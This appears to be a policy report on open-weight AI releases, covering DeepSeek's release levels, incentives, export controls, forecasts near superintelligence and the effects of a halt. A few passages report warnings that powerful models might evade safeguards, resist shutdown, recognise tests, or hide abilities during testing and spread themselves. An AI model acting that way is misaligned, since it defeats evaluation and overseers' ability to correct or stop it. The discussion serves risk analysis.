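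- It did not close any particular model, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out.
- It did not rule out publishing a model at or beyond the frontier. Such a model needs a sufficient margin of safety, and DeepSeek decides what is sufficient.
- It set no numerical limits. The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to Actualno.
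- It did not undertake to publish its full analysis of the margin for an L3 model. The record is internal, so outsiders could not check it.
- It did not give anyone outside the company a veto. The committee belongs to DeepSeek, and outside members are optional.
- It has to consider a phased release at L2, but it does not have to carry one out.

The policy does not oblige DeepSeek to publish a model that meets every condition for release, and the company can still keep it closed for commercial reasons. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, so it can change the conditions.

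DeepSeek's most checkable promise is a small one, to publish with every future model a statement of which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. Actualno cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety test results. If DeepSeek keeps the promise, outsiders will be able to see whether it followed its own procedure, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

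DeepSeek can keep Liang's pledge under the new policy only if every one of its strongest models has a sufficient margin. That may be easy while the company trails the leaders, since few of its models will reach L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports both the commitment to open weights and the restriction at the top level. The company now generally prefers openness but no longer promises to publish all its weights.

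### Who still publishes flagship weights

Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Mistral still publish the weights of their flagship models. A company that wanted to avoid DeepSeek's hosted service could run one of these models on its own machines. Inc. Russia also names Alibaba as an alternative, but since November only its smaller models have been an option.

Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi are Chinese, so the export rules would apply to them if their models passed a threshold. Moonshot has the most at stake, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its successors are unlikely to be much smaller. Xiaomi had no model above 2 trillion in October, but ChinaTalk expected its next release to exceed that size. Mistral, in France, needs no Chinese licence, but it had no model among the top 50 in the Center for a New American Security's April 2026 index.

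## Whether open releases would continue near superintelligence

The companies that still publish their flagship weights do so while AI is well short of superintelligence. Whether anyone would publish much stronger models is a forecast, and a forecast needs a definite event. Take the time when the best AI systems can do most AI research without human help. The event is that some developer then releases the weights of a model within a year of the frontier. Four things would have to be true of that developer:

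1. It can afford to train such a model.
2. It gains more by publishing the weights than by keeping them.
3. Its government lets it publish.
4. Its own risk rules let it publish.

One willing developer is enough, so the event is likelier than it looks from any single company's plans.

### Whether a follower could afford the model

Followers have needed surprisingly little computation so far, partly because they can learn from the leaders' models.

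Training costs are rising, though. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If the cost then doubles every ten months, the rate NTIA quoted, it will reach about $12 billion three years later. A developer following the frontier at a tenth of that cost would still pay $1.2 billion. Alibaba or Meta could afford that, but a startup like Moonshot would have to persuade investors that it can earn the money back from a model it gives away.

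Chips may be the harder limit. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He wanted the United States to keep China from getting that many chips. The controls he supported would not restrict publication, but Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so controls that worked as he hoped could end open releases near the frontier without a ban. The delays that Reuters reported at Z.ai and Moonshot in late 2026 suggest that limits on chips had already begun to hurt Chinese developers.

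### Why followers publish and leaders don't

The revenue a developer gives up by publishing a model depends on how good the free alternatives are. Suppose its model saves a customer $100 of work, the best free model saves $90, and both cost the same to run. The developer can charge at most $10 extra for access. If the free model saves only $40, the developer can charge up to $60 extra. A company whose model is no better than the free ones loses almost nothing by giving it away, and it may gain users, recruits and cloud customers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu switched from closed models to open ones. Its Chinese rivals were already giving theirs away by then. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose more by publishing their models, because those models are further ahead of the free ones.

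Some companies can profit from releasing even frontier models openly because they earn their money elsewhere, a motive that Özcan and colleagues also list. Meta released open models while earning its money from its apps. Nvidia may be a better example, since it trains open models and sells the chips people run them on.

Kimi K3 is the closest thing to a test of what a trailing developer does when it catches up. AKE Group reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot still published the weights, but its licence required large hosting companies to negotiate terms before hosting the model. Alibaba then published its largest Qwen 3.8 models while seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue, according to Tech Policy Press. By November, however, it was keeping its newest flagship closed.

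A revenue-sharing licence could make open releases continue for longer than the $60 example implies, because the developer keeps some income from its lead. However, the developer can enforce the licence only against hosts that a court can reach, and under K3's terms a company that runs the model inside its own products pays nothing.

A developer's incentives would change again if its model became worth more for internal research than for serving customers. Suppose a chip earns $2 an hour when the model serves customers, but produces $5 an hour of value when the model does research on its successor. Each hour a chip spent serving customers would then cost the developer $3. Publishing the weights would be even worse for the developer, because rivals could use the same model for their own research, paying only to run it.

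A mid-ranked company would still gain little by closing its model, since others could already download one as good. The company with the best open model would face the most pressure to close. If it did, the next-best open developer would face the same pressure, though weaker. Companies could close their models one after another in this way, and the best free model would fall further and further behind. This would stop at a company whose model is too weak to sell, or at one like Nvidia that profits from the release itself.

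### A standard to spread or an asset to keep

Governments have reasons to want their companies' models used widely. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries that adopt free Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this using technology to carry rules, and thinks it works better than exporting rules alone. France has backed Mistral's open models partly to gain independence in AI. A model needn't be the best to serve such aims. When DeepSeek released V4, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) noted that it trailed American models on benchmarks but might still reshape the geopolitics of AI.

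The opposite motive is to keep a strategic asset at home. Özcan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the United States might encourage open release up to some level of capability but protect the strongest models as national security assets. China's draft export controls appear to reflect the same motive.

These motives conflict less than they seem to, because a government can spread a standard with a cheap model that does most jobs adequately and still guard the best model. It could let companies publish a model once they have a better one, or publish the tier below their best. As models approach superintelligence, the value of the best model rises steeply, probably without a similar rise in the value of having foreign companies build on the second-best. The natural compromise is therefore to continue releases with a growing delay.

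Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, explains in Tech Policy Press why Beijing has so far been relaxed about open releases. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, because China monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise and the largest models need expensive hardware. Officials worry more about cyberattacks on Chinese systems, and might also worry more if someone demonstrated that a model can help design a pathogen. But Chinese companies trail American ones by about six months, so officials can expect the Americans to meet any new danger first. Chinese officials would then have time to block a release or require a fix before allowing it.

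That policy makes sense for a follower when progress is slow. It fails if a Chinese company takes the lead, because no one would be ahead to give warning. It also fails if American developers keep their strongest models private and say little about them, or if several years' worth of progress starts to happen in six months. Officials have already raised their estimate of the danger. In September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might evade their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to Actualno.

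The United States has less of a policy on its own open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Washington has been more concerned with foreign open models. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open models, and that American technology companies large and small objected.

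Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the asset view furthest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve superintelligence, and they compare this standoff to nuclear deterrence. They also want states to keep the chips and weights behind weaponisable AI away from terrorists, much as they do with fissile material. By this reasoning, even hostile powers share an interest in stopping certain releases. Wang joined Meta later that year to run its AI work, and Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the model's weights.

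A state that expects to lose the race might publish all of its companies' models, because doing so could deny the winner a monopoly. But if China did this, American cloud companies could run far more copies of those models than China could.

### Release rules that move with the frontier

DeepSeek's levels compare a new model with the best open and closed ones, and only a model at or above the closed frontier (L3) needs a documented margin of safety. To see what follows, suppose that a single score measured hacking ability, and compare DeepSeek's levels with a rule that forbids publishing anything above 70:

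| Year | Best closed model | Best open model | New DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's level | Fixed limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 50 | L2 | Publish |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 65 | L2 | Publish |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 80 | L2 | Withhold |
| 4 | 120 | 95 | 90 | L1 | Withhold |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A developer that stays behind the closed frontier never meets the strictest test, however capable its models become. The model scoring 90 would have been classified as L3 in either of the first two years, but in the fourth year it is released under standard procedures because another developer has already published a better one.

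L2 is not a free pass, since it still requires a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval. L1 requires neither.

Other companies also move the marks, so DeepSeek's American rivals partly determine what it may publish under a policy meant to govern its own releases. ChinaTechNews describes the upper mark as the leading closed models accessible through an API. If Anthropic sells access to a stronger model, that mark rises, and DeepSeek reaches L3 later than it would if Anthropic kept the model to itself.

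There is an argument for judging an open release by comparison with models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge in biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from anyone who could download those open models instead, though OpenAI's study concluded that the release could still add some biological capability.

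In the same tests, the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing each release only with what people already had can miss this progress, because each could add only a little while the whole field approached expert level. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable, and they want developers to review the trend as well as the latest model.

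DeepSeek is not the only company with a rule of this kind. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company policy hosted by the evaluation group METR, requires protection for unreleased weights unless the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model on the market. There is little point in guarding a model that is worse than a free download, but the rule again makes protection depend on what others have released.

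### Release rules with fixed limits

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 starts from red lines that apply regardless of what a developer's rivals have done. If a model crosses one, the developer suspends or postpones the release. Tse and colleagues set a lower limit for open weights than for a hosted model, so a model that passes as a hosted service could still fail as an open release. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it, since its behaviour on release day can understate that.

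The limit can still rise over time, because the framework weighs a model's abilities against society's capacity to withstand misuse. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would make some biological knowledge less dangerous. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a post that calls a blanket ban naive, jokingly asks whether an old GPT model's weights would still matter once a friendly superintelligence is helping people colonise Mars. Because this limit rises only when defences improve, it may rise much more slowly than the one under DeepSeek's rule, which rises when a competitor ships a better model.

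The framework still relies partly on comparison. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter testing for those well below it. When the frontier is close to superintelligence, a model well below it might still be past a red line, and lighter testing could miss this.

A fixed limit also requires an assumption about who the attacker is. A model might let an organised team with a year and a million dollars do serious harm but be useless to a lone amateur. Zhang finds that developers often leave this assumption implicit, and proposes that they state it before testing, as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial. His attacker profile covers technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Comparison-based rules need the same information, because a model's added risk depends on what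 the attacker could already do. Even a perfect profile wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and Zhang leaves that question open.

It is also unclear whether any test could show that a very capable model is safe to release. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer of closed models can't rule that out, an honest developer of open models will struggle to document a sufficient margin at L3. Documenting that margin is harder still when models recognise that they are being tested, which Tse and colleagues report as a growing problem.

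Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking, might help. Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences. But an attacker can still paste the missing material into the conversation, and a model capable of original research might work out some of it.

All of this assumes that companies follow their rules. In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests in its documentation, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek adopted its policy a year later, and the policy has not yet stopped a release.

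### What automated research does to the lag

Automated research may extend the leader's head start, so a developer that meets its own release rules could still have nothing near the frontier to publish. Amodei similarly argued in a 2025 essay that a country's temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems help make smarter ones.

A simple model shows when that happens. Suppose the leader needs *T* months to get from today's level to a point near superintelligence, and the follower moves at *k* times the leader's speed over the same ground. The follower then needs *T*/*k* months. If it starts *L* months behind, it arrives this many months after the leader:

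*L* + *T*(1/*k* − 1)

With a starting lag of six months, the final lag is:

| Follower's speed (*k*) | Leader takes 12 months | Leader takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 2 months | 5 months |

In the middle row, the leader accelerates and pulls far ahead in capability, but the lag stays at six months because the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later. Automated research lengthens the lag only if the follower gains less from it than the leader did at the same stage.

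The follower might well progress more slowly than the leader. Research agents and the experiments they design need chips, and the leading American companies have many more of them. A leader that stops selling access to its best models also prevents others from distilling them. Both push *k* below 1, and if the follower moves at half the leader's speed for a year, the lag reaches 18 months. The follower would then have no model within a year of the frontier to publish, even if it wanted to.

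Other factors raise *k*. The follower knows which approaches worked, and it may be able to use a stronger model than it could have built alone. Open releases help only developers who have nothing better. Weights from Moonshot can speed up every company behind Moonshot but are of little use to Anthropic. They do less for Moonshot itself, which already has the model and gains only what outsiders discover with it. Open releases therefore narrow the gaps among followers more than the gap between the first follower and the leader.

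### When people want the releases to stop

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, weighs the harm against the benefits in unusually concrete terms. He considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimates that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million. (An extra chance of 0.1% a year would give 30,000 deaths, and he thinks the true figure is somewhat higher than 0.1%.)

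He nevertheless thinks such releases are probably worth it, because outside researchers can study open weights to learn how to keep AI under control, and the public learns more about what AI can do. He considers later systems so dangerous that even a small reduction in the danger matters a lot. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing those expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would offset the deaths he expects the release to cause in a year. He still wouldn't campaign for such releases, because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit.

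Safety researchers may not use the biggest open models, which would weaken the argument that releasing them helps safety research. One commenter looked for evidence that researchers had used DeepSeek's V3 or R1, rather than the small distilled versions, and found little. If small models are enough for this work, releasing only those would bring most of the benefit.

Greenblatt expects the harms of open release to outweigh the benefits once models make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Near superintelligence, he opposes open release unless someone has largely solved the problem of keeping AI under control. He guessed that large companies and governments would by then be somewhat unlikely to want to continue releasing models openly, but said that commercial motives could in principle persist at any level of capability and that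 developers might underestimate their models' capabilities. A commenter described a scenario in which a dangerous model hides its abilities during testing, its developer publishes it, and it starts to spread by itself.

The events of 2026 haven't settled whether Greenblatt guessed right. Moonshot published K3 even though, by its own account, an early version had already helped develop it. Nobody has shown whether K3 makes AI research as a whole 1.5 times faster.

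*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for delaying open releases rather than stopping them. It would prefer open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier so that the world can prepare. If they catch up, it favours a compulsory waiting period during which defenders could use the model before its weights are public. Z.ai did something like this voluntarily with GLM-5.3. Near superintelligence, the wait would have to be long enough for defenders to fix the problems the model finds, and nobody knows how long that is.

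One argument for open weights gets stronger as models become more capable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, only an open model can truly belong to its user, and if AI becomes central to the economy, this might separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". Özcan and colleagues, who favour withholding the most dangerous models, concede that withholding them could leave most of the world without access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

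The yeoman argument is a good reason to keep capable models widely available. It is less convincing as a defence against concentrated power, because owning a model doesn't supply the hardware needed to compete with it. Papadatos is more convincing about hospitals, which depend on old equipment and small technical staffs. The few developers who would have to publish their models are free to ignore both arguments.

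### Rough odds

Forecasts about open models have a mixed record. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close quickly. The average lag did shrink. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected developers to keep publishing more capable models in the near future, and they did. Neither forecast extends to superintelligence. AISI measured a shorter lag in hacking, but warned that even this result did not predict how future open models would compare.

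The figures below are judgements, and each row assumes that the conditions above it hold. The conditions are linked. A company that badly wants to publish will tend to write rules that allow it to, so the figure in the last row is higher than it would be for a developer chosen at random.

| Condition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some developer has a model within a year of the frontier and could publish it | 50% | 70% | 90% |
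| It gains more by publishing | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Its government permits it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Its own rules permit it | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| All four | 2% | 12% | 37% |

The central estimate is about a one in eight chance that open releases would continue near superintelligence. It is low mainly because the leading open developer may lack the incentive to release its models and its government may not consent. Both the incentive and the consent would be more likely if that developer were a company like Nvidia in a country that saw open models as its main export. A serious attack using a downloaded model would lower the probability towards the figure in the low column.

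The odds depend heavily on the one-year cut-off. A developer gives up much less by publishing a model two years behind the frontier, and its government has less reason to guard it. DeepSeek's rule would probably class such a model as L1 or L2, although a fixed red line might still block its release. At least one such release is more likely than not, but if AI is improving at the pace assumed in the forecast, the model could be far less capable than those at the frontier.

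## How a halt to open releases would change the number of capable actors

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, organisations could keep running and sharing the models they had already downloaded, such as Kimi K3, but those models would fall behind as the best closed models improved. The effect of a halt therefore depends on how capable actors are counted. The fixed-level count is the number of actors whose AI exceeds a set level of ability, such as being able to turn a security fix into a working attack. The frontier count is the number whose AI is within a set distance of the best AI at the time.

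A halt to open releases would reduce the number of actors near the frontier, which matters for whether one actor or several hold power over AI. It would not change the number of actors with models above a fixed level of capability. That number matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital remains dangerous after a better one comes out.

Forecasts of training compute suggest that, even without a halt, far more models will pass a fixed compute threshold than will be near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, but that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030,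 but only 11 that year within a factor of ten of the largest (its extreme scenarios give 3 and 56). Both forecasts count models, and one company can train several, but the contrast should hold for companies too.

### How far the last open model would fall behind

Suppose the best open model is 8 ECI points behind the frontier when releases stop, the average gap in early 2026, and the frontier then rises by *r* points a year. After *t* years the gap is:

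8 + *rt*

If the frontier keeps advancing at about its recent pace of 15 points a year, the last open model will trail it by 23 points one year after a halt. Someone still relying on that model would be about as far behind as someone who had only GPT-4, which scored 126, when GPT-5 came out with a score of 150.

| Rise of the frontier | Gap after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
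| 10 points a year | 13 | 18 | 28 |
| 15 points a year | 15.5 | 23 | 38 |
| 30 points a year | 23 | 38 | 68 |

The gap one year into a halt depends more on the pace of frontier progress than on the starting gap. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the starting gap, which puts the gap after a year at 22 to 26 points. Doubling the pace would add 15 points.

The formula assumes that the frontier rises steadily, although it jumps with each big release. It also leaves out closed models that outsiders can't test, so the true gap would be larger. And it assumes that nobody improves the last open model, which is almost certainly wrong. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the index in December 2024, and by May 2025 an updated R1, built on the same base model, scored 142.

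That gain of nine points in five months is bigger than the starting gap. But it came largely from reinforcement learning, which developers now apply before they publish, so adapters who started from K3 could expect less. If together they gained 5 points a year, the gap after a year would be 18 points instead of 23.

If the best model's score rises by 15 points a year, a near-frontier model is one within 15 points of the best. An open model that didn't improve would drop out of that group after five or six months, and one that improved by 5 points a year would drop out after eight or nine months.

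### What operators and adapters would lose

Operators would notice little at first, since their models would work as well as before. The number able to run K3 would probably grow, because the price of a given amount of AI computing has halved about every two years. At that rate, the three servers that cost $420,000 a year might cost $210,000 by late 2028. But K3 would fall behind the frontier, and of the thousands of organisations that could run a near-frontier model before the halt, almost none could do so a year later. The exceptions would be the developers and anyone to whom they licensed weights privately.

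Adapters would lose the most, because they depend on new open models to build on. Cursor, for example, built its models on Kimi K2.5. After a halt, it could start its next model from an ageing open one, pay a closed developer to fine-tune a model for it without receiving the weights, or train its own from scratch. Cursor may have enough computing power to train its own, so a halt could turn a few of the richest adapters into independent developers.

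After a halt, actors that adapt open-weight models would have to move quickly to build their own near-frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so an actor that waited two years would pay 4 to 12 times as much.

A halt would hardly affect independent developers. They could no longer study their rivals' new models, as Moonshot studied DeepSeek-V3. Those that had released open models would also lose outsiders' improvements, but they could charge more for access.

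### Which independent developers would remain

Epoch AI lists 33 models that developers had trained with at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Sorted by developer, they come from 12 organisations in four countries:

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
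| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

The total happens to equal the estimate of 12 near-frontier developers in late 2026, but only six developers are on both lists. DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing from this one because they got near the frontier with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Aramco and Inflection paid for large training runs but are not near the frontier. The list may also be incomplete, since Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models.

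The same two countries lead in wider counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. "Notable" is a loose standard that includes highly cited research models. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led on the ECI since 2023 has been American.

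A year after a complete halt, perhaps ten independent developers would be near the frontier, five American and five Chinese, though a reasonable guess could be anywhere from about 6 to 16. None of the five American companies needs open weights to stay there. Two of the seven Chinese developers now near the frontier might drop out because they could no longer learn from rivals' models. The low estimate assumes a crackdown on distillation at the same time, and the high one includes ByteDance, Nvidia, Mistral and a few companies that used to adapt open models.

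| | Near the frontier before the halt | Near the frontier a year later | At or above K3's level a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | About 12 | About 10 | About 15 |
| Other adapters | Tens to a few hundred | Almost none | Tens to a few hundred |
| Other operators | Thousands | Almost none | Thousands, and rising |

### Partial halts, and a pause by the leaders

If only one company stopped releasing open models, rather than all of them, the others would still release models about as capable. In February 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with an ECI of 148.2. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 146.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 146.5. If Moonshot had not released K2.5 openly, the best open model would have scored 1.6 points lower, which is less than six weeks of progress at 15 points a year and well within the margin of error.

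A halt by one country could matter much more, depending on the country. If American companies stopped, the best open models would still be Chinese and the gap would not change. If Chinese companies stopped, people would have to use models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, or 7.4 points below K2.5. The gap would roughly double to about 15 points, which is the very edge of near-frontier. This estimate may be too high, because Meta and Thinking Machines have published newer models since, and the American government might respond to a Chinese halt by encouraging more. Chinese developers would still count as capable actors, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could go on training models of the same rank without releasing them.

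In the opposite case, the leading closed developers pause frontier training while the open developers carry on. At 15 points a year, the open developers would close the 8-point gap in a little over six months. That assumes they kept up their pace, which is plausible because they could distil the models they were trying to match. Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

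The closest analogue to a pause in the literature is a performance ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of programs that recognise handwritten digits. These passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more spending brought the leaders almost no improvement while everyone else caught up. A pause would set a similar limit, but only for the leaders who had agreed to it. Followers would reach that limit and could then pass it, becoming the new frontier.

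So a pause by the leading developers alone would increase the number of both operators and independent developers with near-frontier AI. Thousands of operators could download a model as good as the best closed one. If the pause lasted a year, developers who started it up to two years behind and kept advancing could end it no more than one year behind. That might bring the number of independent developers near the frontier to between 15 and 20.

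The leaders might stay ahead if they had better models in private than the ones they sold, or if they kept improving their methods during the pause and jumped ahead as soon as it ended. Catching up would also take longer on unfamiliar work, where open models trailed by 8 to 10 months.

| Case | Gap after a year, in ECI points | Independent developers near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Releases continue | 8 | About 12 |
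| One company stops | About 10 | About 12 |
| China stops | About 15 | About 12 |
| Everyone stops | 23 | About 10 |
| Leaders pause, others continue | None | 15 to 20 |

### Cheaper training

After a complete halt, actors could still reach K3's level without K3's weights, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy, and four years later it cost $5. Such falls come from better chips, algorithms and data.

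Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less money, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, which helps the leaders too. In their hypothetical example, as efficiency improves, a large investor gets a capability first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual, by which time the large investor is well past it.

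For a worked example, take a capability that costs 10^26 operations to train today, and suppose efficiency triples every year. After three years it costs:

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. At the price DeepSeek assumed for chip time, the bill falls from about $170 million to about $6 million, and cheaper chips would cut it to a bit over $2 million. (As with V3, this leaves out staff and failed experiments.)

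The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues with data up to 2023, is that training efficiency triples each year. A crude check gives about the same answer. V3 beat GPT-4 on the ECI 21 months after GPT-4's release, with less than a sixth of the training compute. That implies a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, or more if one accounts for V3's higher score.

Other estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four and five times a year from two generations of Llama models. The confidence interval for the first estimate runs from no gain to tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

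*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a high estimate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the computation needed to reach that level. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average, and the author expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year.

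The choice of estimate changes the result completely:

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years | Chip time at DeepSeek's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| 10 times | 10^23 | $170,000 |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | $21,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | $800 |

If the gain is twofold, only a well-funded company could train the model after three years, but if it is tenfold, a university department could. The last row is hard to believe. Gains of that size probably either can't continue for three years or partly measure something else. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter accepted that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress.

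Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency needs explaining. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs aren't very different. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including data generated by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% as much computation to train.

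Gains may also be larger for those who train larger models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over older designs when more computation is used for training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that at 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models in general. The paper's experiments were small (none above 10^18 operations), so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds near the frontier. If it does, better algorithms mainly help companies that already have many chips, and an individual would wait longer for capability X than a single average rate of progress implies.

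None of this raises the number of frontier actors by much. If a leader spends ten times as much as a follower and both become three times as efficient, the leader still has ten times the effective computation. Leaders also raise their spending faster and keep their best methods private. Pilz and colleagues note that unpublished methods reach others mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent rediscovery. A halt that covered papers as well as weights would slow the followers further.

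### Distillation, theft and leaks

Distillation can help increase the number of actors near the frontier, because whenever the leader sells access to a better model, followers can train on its outputs. A halt to open releases would not stop this, but the leader could at least partly stop it by restricting its API. Chinese developers had already run into such limits in late 2026.

A halt would make stealing weights more attractive, since there would be no free substitute. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state that stole a frontier model would immediately become an operator at the frontier, and an adapter if it had the staff. It would not become an independent developer, and its copy would become outdated, as copies of K3 would. It would also have no reason to share the model, so a theft might add only one actor at the frontier.

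A public leak has the same effect as an open release, as when someone posted LLaMA's weights in 2023 without Meta's consent. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of such a leak every year, there would be one about every two years. After each leak, the latest openly available model would be the leaked one, so the halt would in effect start again from that date. Companies protect their best models much better now than Meta protected LLaMA, so 5% may be too high, but the rate would have to be very low for a halt to last a decade without a leak.

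### Withholding as a way to buy time

If cheaper training eventually raises the number of actors at a fixed capability level anyway, the case for withholding weights has to rest on delaying that increase. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

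She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can track the frontier because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. A fixed level becomes harder to control as the resources needed to reach it shrink. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants, and eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even with the help of a physical bottleneck, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

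Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Hospitals and power companies could rework their security with help from the best closed models. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind alongside limits on the models themselves. Toner supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer, and wants better forecasts so that people start preparing sooner.

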